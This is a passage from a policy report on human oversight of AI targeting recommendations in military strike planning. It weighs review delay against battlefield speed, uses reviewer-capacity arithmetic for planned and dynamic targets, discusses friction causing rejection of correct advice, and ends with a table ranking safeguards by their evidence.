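Protecting officers who refuse could also shelter those who do so out of laziness or excessive caution. The record of first judgements and outcomes limits this because it shows whose refusals tend to be right. The case for this mechanism rests on reasoning about incentives, and no experiment has tested it on targeting staff.

### Whether delay loses battles

All these measures take time, and an enemy may not wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that even a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula raises a broader doubt about whether a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different.

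The objection holds for some weapons. The Trophy and Iron Fist systems protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other systems intercept artillery shells within seconds of detecting them. Nobody can review those engagements one at a time, so people have to exercise judgement earlier, when they pre-authorise them. The targets are also projectiles rather than buildings that may contain children.

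Planned strikes, by contrast, leave time for review. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were dynamic, emerging in real time, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. That leaves roughly 9,000, or 70%, that were presumably planned. Reviewing each of these for 30 minutes would take about ten reviewers a day. In the 48 hours before the war, when Albergotti's sources would expect a last review, 21 reviewers on 12-hour shifts could have spent half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets without delaying the war.

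Dynamic targets are the hardest to review, because a mobile launcher may drive away during a ten-minute check. They averaged about 105 a day, so two reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, but a commander may reasonably accept a shorter check when a launcher is about to fire. Deptula's point also has merit for a larger war, in which planned targets might number in the tens of thousands. But a military can review fixed targets in peacetime and needs to recheck only those whose use may have changed.

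According to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told his commanders that a disciplined and lawful force is "more lethal, not less". His memo does not prove this, but arithmetic supports part of it. If 130 of 13,000 targets are wrong, at least 130 attacks use weapons and aircraft without hitting the enemy.

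### Whether friction makes people reject good advice

The opposite worry, which the experiments give some support, is that obstacles will make staff reject more correct recommendations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* notes that forcing functions also made people rely less on correct predictions. The veterinary radiologists who made their own judgment first also gained less from good advice.

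In a hypothetical case, a cell receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and rejects 10 wrong ones and 10 correct ones. After the headquarters adds friction, the cell rejects 25 wrong ones and 40 correct ones. Its total mistakes, counting wrong recommendations accepted and correct ones rejected, rise from 50 to 65, but it attacks 15 fewer wrong targets.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of a rejection. If a rejected warehouse goes back for a second check, most of the 30 extra rejections cause a delay of hours. But if rejecting means ignoring a missile on its way to a ship, a single rejection may get the crew killed. Friction therefore belongs where a wrong approval is irreversible and a wrong rejection is easy to correct, as with most fixed buildings.

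### The mechanisms ranked by evidence

| Rank | Mechanism | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judging before seeing the advice | Randomised civilian experiments, with one clear failure | Less benefit from correct advice |
| 2 | Alternatives and easily checked explanations | Five studies on explanations; little on showing alternatives | Reading time; misplaced trust if checking is hard |
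| 3 | Volume limits and minimum review time | Studies of drivers; capacity arithmetic | More staff or fewer strikes |
| 4 | Blocks on expired records | Reporting on Minab | Delays; routine waivers |
| 5 | Planted errors and records of decisions | Experiments showing that people miss planted errors | Review time; loss of trust |
| 6 | Abort points and manual fallback | Accidents | Slower work during practice |
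| 7 | Protection for those who refuse | Reasoning about incentives | Shelter for excessive caution |

The best order for a headquarters to adopt these mechanisms may differ from this ranking. Blocking expired records ranks fourth because nobody has run a trial, but it would take little to implement and addresses the error behind the worst known case. Volume limits are almost a precondition for the others, because an officer with 20 seconds per target cannot write down a first judgement, compare alternatives or explain a refusal.
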